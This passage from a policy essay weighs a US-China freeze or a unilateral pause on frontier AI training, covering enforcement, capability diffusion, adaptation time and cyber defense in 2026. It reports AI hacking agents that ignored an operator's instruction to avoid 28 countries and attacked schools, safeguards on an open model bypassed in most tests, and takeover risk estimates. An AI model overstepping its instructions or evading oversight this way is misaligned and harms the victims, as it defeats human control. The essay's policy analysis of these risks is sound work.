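If China has a 20% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, China should accept any freeze worth more than 40 points, while the United States would need one worth 77. Because China would probably lose the race, it would have a reason to stop even if it thought the risk of catastrophe was zero. A greater risk makes both countries more willing to accept a freeze.

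The United States leads in compute, and its lead may well grow. This supports this argument, because a limit on training would prevent the United States from using most of that lead to build stronger models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

The table also complicates Anthropic's argument that talks will go best when the United States is far ahead. A large lead makes China more willing to stop but the United States less willing. If both countries value a freeze at 60 points and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, they will agree only in the last row, where the race is even. On these assumptions, a short lead would make a mutual pause easier to negotiate, even though it makes a unilateral pause so risky.

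### Why China might see a freeze as containment

These numbers depend on China sharing the American view of the race. If Chinese leaders thought they had a 60% chance of winning, they would need a freeze to be worth at least 65 points at a 10% risk. They have some reason for confidence. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Global Times. Moonshot's best model is only a few months behind the frontier. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of building a rival governance body and relying on open models. A ban on larger training runs would hurt that strategy, because open models win users by keeping up with closed ones.

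A freeze might also preserve an American advantage. Companies could keep using the models they already had, and the most capable ones are American and closed. The United States would also have more chips to run them on. Chinese leaders might suspect that the Americans secretly had stronger models, or that a later president would leave the agreement and start from a better position.

Some of the draft's terms address these concerns. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. If China joined, it could therefore expect to buy the Nvidia chips that the United States now denies it, provided that inspectors could monitor them. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that checks on how a country uses its chips could replace broad bans on selling them. Such an arrangement would be one form of the cooperation Lee asks about. The draft would also give China the same veto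 as the United States.

Sales of chipmaking machines, by contrast, would need the consent of the whole council, so the United States could keep blocking them. Scher and colleagues explain that a country might otherwise join, build its own chip industry with the members' equipment, and then leave. From China's perspective, the rule would make permanent the dependence it is trying to escape.

China's objections to Amodei's plan therefore don't rule out a mutual freeze, but they suggest that to get one, Washington would have to give up most of its controls on chip sales, admit Chinese inspectors to American data centers and accept the same limits as a rival it believes it is beating. The principle that the risks are shared has support in China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes experts who argue that no winner of the AI race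 could escape the risks. But nobody in either government has offered a freeze on terms like these.

### The power needed to enforce it

Belrose objected in 2023 that enforcing a worldwide pause would take some degree of global tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan. The plan would concentrate AI chips at known sites, require approval for medium-sized training runs and track researchers. The inspectors' tools might let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely. If the agreement worked, two governments would control most of the world's AI computing.

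Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give countries time to decide who should have that power. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, would see a halt as a large and certain loss of freedom to guard against a remote danger.

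They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research without having become tyrannies. Manheim made a similar point about earlier treaties. But AI chips have far more uses than enriched uranium, so a government that could cut off computing could put pressure on businesses, universities and the press.

The design of the agreement can reduce this danger. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, that inspection methods protect trade secrets, and that checks apply only to large-scale computing. The draft follows the first recommendation, since neither the United States nor China could act through the council alone. This protects the two countries from each other but gives other states much less protection, because they would have no vote unless the council added them, and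 the two founders might agree to keep the best AI for themselves.

The draft also departs from the third recommendation. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would bring many university laboratories and medium-sized companies under inspection, whereas Baker and colleagues consider only clusters of thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues chose the low figure because 16 chips are too few to break the training limit in a reasonable time.

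Enforcement against outsiders raises the risk of war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly universal membership, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, a former member. The world has survived those failures. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they can't accept even one failure. If that belief is right, threatening to destroy a data center may be justified. But a government that sincerely held it could still attack a country over a project that was harmless or never existed.

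The power an agreement needs depends largely on how low its limits are. A ban on training runs that require tens of thousands of chips would involve a few companies and a few dozen sites, and it would need no checks on researchers. It would be much less intrusive than the draft, but better training methods would undermine it sooner.

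## Whether diffusion is a reason to stop sooner or to prepare

Some advocates of a pause argue that if an ability spreads within months and nobody can take it back, developers should stop before anyone creates it. Other writers agree that abilities will spread but want societies to use the months before they do to build defenses. In 2026, defenders of open-source software got several months' warning of a new hacking ability and found far more flaws than they could check or fix. They seem to need time more than stronger models, but a pause reliably gives them time only if the developers behind the leaders stop too.

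### Easier to copy than to create

Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The largest models need more than a few (Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 35 H100s), but training still takes hundreds of times as many. A government that wants to stop a model from being trained has to watch large data centers, but to contain one that already exists, it would also have to watch every small cluster and know what each one was running.

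A company could delete all its copies of a model and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Someone might also have stolen a copy before monitoring began.

Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, do much of the work of building a model that would, or be modified to do either. A model that automated AI research would count even if it couldn't hurt anyone directly, because it could find better methods using inference alone.

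### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Chip owners get around monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
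| Training thresholds | | Developers train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | Methods keep improving; new designs or heavier use of inference get around the limits |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; an autonomous model spreads by itself |
| Political support | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states | |

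Five of the 15 are almost impossible to reverse. A worldwide frontier-only pause could prevent three of them, listed in the row on dangerous models, for as long as its limit held. It would do little about the other two, which don't depend on frontier-scale training runs.

Governments may find out where the point of no return was only after passing it. Barnett admits that no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, but the policies he recommends fall short of a pause. They include tracking chips, encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, making companies report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China.

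An invisible threshold is a reason for caution at any date, so its existence doesn't determine when a government should stop. That depends on how likely developers are to cross it soon. Nobody can measure that likelihood, but if it were 2% a month, a government that spent a year preparing would have about a 22% chance of being too late. At 0.1% a month, the chance of being too late would be about 1%, and preparing first would look much more sensible.

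The claim that an ability cannot spread if nobody creates it also overlooks the developers that are behind the leader. A developer that stops can guarantee only that it won't be the one to create the ability.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how followers can keep gaining abilities without closing the gap. In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The hardware available at the time turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the methods available turn those operations into performance, *p*:

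*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As hardware and methods improve, two things happen:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5.
- **The performance effect:** a given amount of money buys a better model.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each training run and a follower spends $10 million. If methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold, as in the overhang examples, the follower will match the leader's current level in about 3.4 years. By then, the leader's $1 billion will buy 100 times as much effective compute as it does today, so the leader will be as far ahead as before.

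Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first at the companies that spend the most. Those companies could use their stronger models to protect people from weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

A halt would weaken this defense. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar situation, a ceiling on useful performance, though they don't model a halt. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve while everyone else caught up. A halt would impose a ceiling on the leaders artificially. In the example, if the leader's capability stayed fixed, the follower would close the gap in those 3.4 years.

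The leader would still have more chips, so it could run more copies of its model for defense. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the capability favors attackers. For example, a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a slightly weaker model.

Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few developers have dangerous abilities. The longer the pause lasts, the more developers can afford to train a dangerous model, and stopping them might require global coordination and strict control of compute.

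### Using the time before an ability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that preparations start sooner.

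Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. If the worry is that AI could help a novice to engineer smallpox, governments have to control that ability permanently, even as it becomes cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

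Many of the defenses don't involve AI. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on the whole of society to respond (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*).

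The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, because it relies on a single barrier. One leak of a model's weights, or one discovery that made training much cheaper, could break it. Separate defenses in hospitals, banks and laboratories are less likely to fail all at once.

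Their follow-up essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that nonproliferation can delay access to a capability by a few months at most. They point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Those tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. They admit that earlier transitions were rough, such as the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

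They also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies without Congress.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some resilience measures, such as releasing more open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these measures, though cautiously, because they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. For someone who thinks catastrophic misalignment is likely, the possible loss of control is a strong reason not to release the models.

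Resilience and a pause are compatible, because a pause limits what developers create, not who can use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on capabilities. But the objection to relying on a single barrier also applies to a pause, because a country that had built no other defenses would be in serious trouble if the pause failed.

### How a pause changes the warning time

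The toy model of catching up shows how a pause affects an adaptation buffer. Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away at the leader's pace before the pause, and its followers are seven months behind and publish their weights immediately. All the figures are in months from now.

| | First developer has the ability | Anyone can download it | Length of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader continues | 12 | 19 | 7 |
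| Leader halts alone, followers keep its old pace | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Leader halts alone, followers move at half that pace | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Everyone halts for two years, then resumes at the old pace | 36 | 43 | 7 |

The second row is the worst for defenders. The ability becomes public at the same time as it would have without the halt, but they lose the seven months in which only the leader would have had it. In the third row, they gain 19 months but still have no working model to test their defenses against. They could prepare using forecasts, but these are less useful than a real example.

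When everyone halts, defenders gain two years and keep the warning. An overhang could shorten both.

### Five months' head start in 2026

Hacking is the best test so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before such models became widely available. It also reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

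Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone has checked it, written a fix and delivered the fix to users. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found no more.

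Repairs were slower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service.

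The security company VulnCheck counted only part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record covers open-source software and omits the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The total number of repairs is therefore higher, but many open-source projects clearly can't keep up.

A security fix can help attackers if they see it before users have installed it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had published fixes but not yet shipped them to users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. The computing power cost about $1,000.

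*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program in August. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents also ignored the operator's instruction to avoid 28 countries.

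Still, the spread of these abilities hasn't caused the disaster some people predicted. In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because attacks would have increased without becoming a completely new kind of threat. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. VulnCheck had tracked 442 flaws whose official catalog entries credited Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two.

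### Stronger tools or more time

A pause would have helped most with checking and installing fixes, which depend on people and organizations. Models were already good at finding flaws, with scores on the CyberGym benchmark rising from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. An even better model would mainly have added to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

Repairs are different, because a stronger model might write better ones. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws. Their fixes rarely blocked every known attack without also changing how the software behaved. If developers had paused when the study began in May 2026, defenders would have been left with these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since improved on.

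Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions mostly hurt defenders, who far outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can test software before releasing it. Attackers tend to avoid closed models because companies monitor them, and they can remove the safety training from open ones. This is a strong argument for letting defenders use the best existing models, but a pause on training wouldn't take those models away.

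After a halt, defenders would have better models than attackers until the followers caught up, which would take at least six to seven months at the current lag in hacking ability. If the followers then stopped at the same level, defenders could gradually get ahead, because a model of fixed ability can find only so many flaws in a given program. New code would bring new flaws, but defenders could check it before release. If models instead kept improving, each new one could expose another set of flaws before defenders had dealt with the last.

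### Loss of control over more capable systems

Adaptation buffers help little if the first system to escape human control causes a catastrophe. Toner says explicitly that the argument for them doesn't cover AI takeover. People have no experience with machines smarter than themselves, whereas they have long dealt with criminals who use new tools.

If models at the level where the leaders stop are controllable, followers add to this danger only by going further. But if the leaders stop too late, every company that catches up adds risk. Suppose each company at the frontier has a 1% chance per month of causing a takeover, as in the AI Futures Project's example. Over a year, the total risk is about 30% with three companies and 52% with six. This supports stopping sooner, before models reach the level at which each additional developer adds risk.

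A leader could also train a model, realize that it was uncontrollable, and decide never to use it. Pilz and colleagues note that cheaper training would still let someone else build a similar model later. A unilateral halt therefore helps only if it slows the followers, leads them to stop, or gives researchers time to develop control methods that the followers then use.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that would set a company back less if no rival joined it. The company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals carried on. A three-month trial would lose it at most three months of its lead if the rivals behind it advanced at the pace it had kept before the pause. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to agree in advance on a conditional pause, because they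 would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how others would respond.

A worldwide pause helps most against this danger, because followers couldn't legally move past the old frontier either. It would have to include limits on research or a compute threshold that falls over time, because better methods make a fixed threshold less effective.

### Misuse of abilities already released

A pause on training would not recall models that are already released, such as GLM-5.3. As followers catch up with today's best closed models, more people will get similar abilities without a company monitoring how they use them. This spread makes misuse worse, but it would happen whether or not the leading developers paused. A pause might even delay it slightly, because followers would have no newer models to learn from.

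A worldwide pause would give schools, hospitals and small companies time to defend themselves against a known set of threats. A unilateral pause would give them that time only until other developers published models more capable than any that existed when it began. Neither would help much if governments and companies didn't use the time to prepare.

Time matters even more in biology, where a stronger model may not make up for the attacker's advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used, and governments could introduce it without a pause.

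### A rival state's advantage

When countries compete directly, the harm is that followers reach the frontier at all. Pilz and colleagues explain that a small advantage can bring large rewards in such competition. A country that lost its lead could be worse off against a rival even if its own models were as capable as before. A unilateral pause makes this danger worse, while a worldwide pause would keep the rival from using that time to overtake.

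A unilateral pause gives up less if the American lead is mainly in compute, as Parrack argues. A short slowdown would use up some of the research lead, but the chips would still be available later.

A country that continues AI development could also lose its lead if a rival stole the results. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American companies shouldn't develop more capable AI until they can keep out government hackers. In July, the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. A foreign intelligence service that stole an AI able to automate research could eliminate the American lead immediately.

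Suppose a leader with an eight-month lead could prevent such a theft by pausing for three months to improve its security. If its followers advanced as fast as the leader had before the pause, pausing would shorten the lead by three months, while a theft would eliminate it. The pause would be worthwhile if the chance of theft without it were above 3/8, or about 38%. If the followers advanced half as fast, the pause would shorten the lead by a month and a half, and the threshold would fall to about 19%. A company that could improve its security without stopping would not need this pause.
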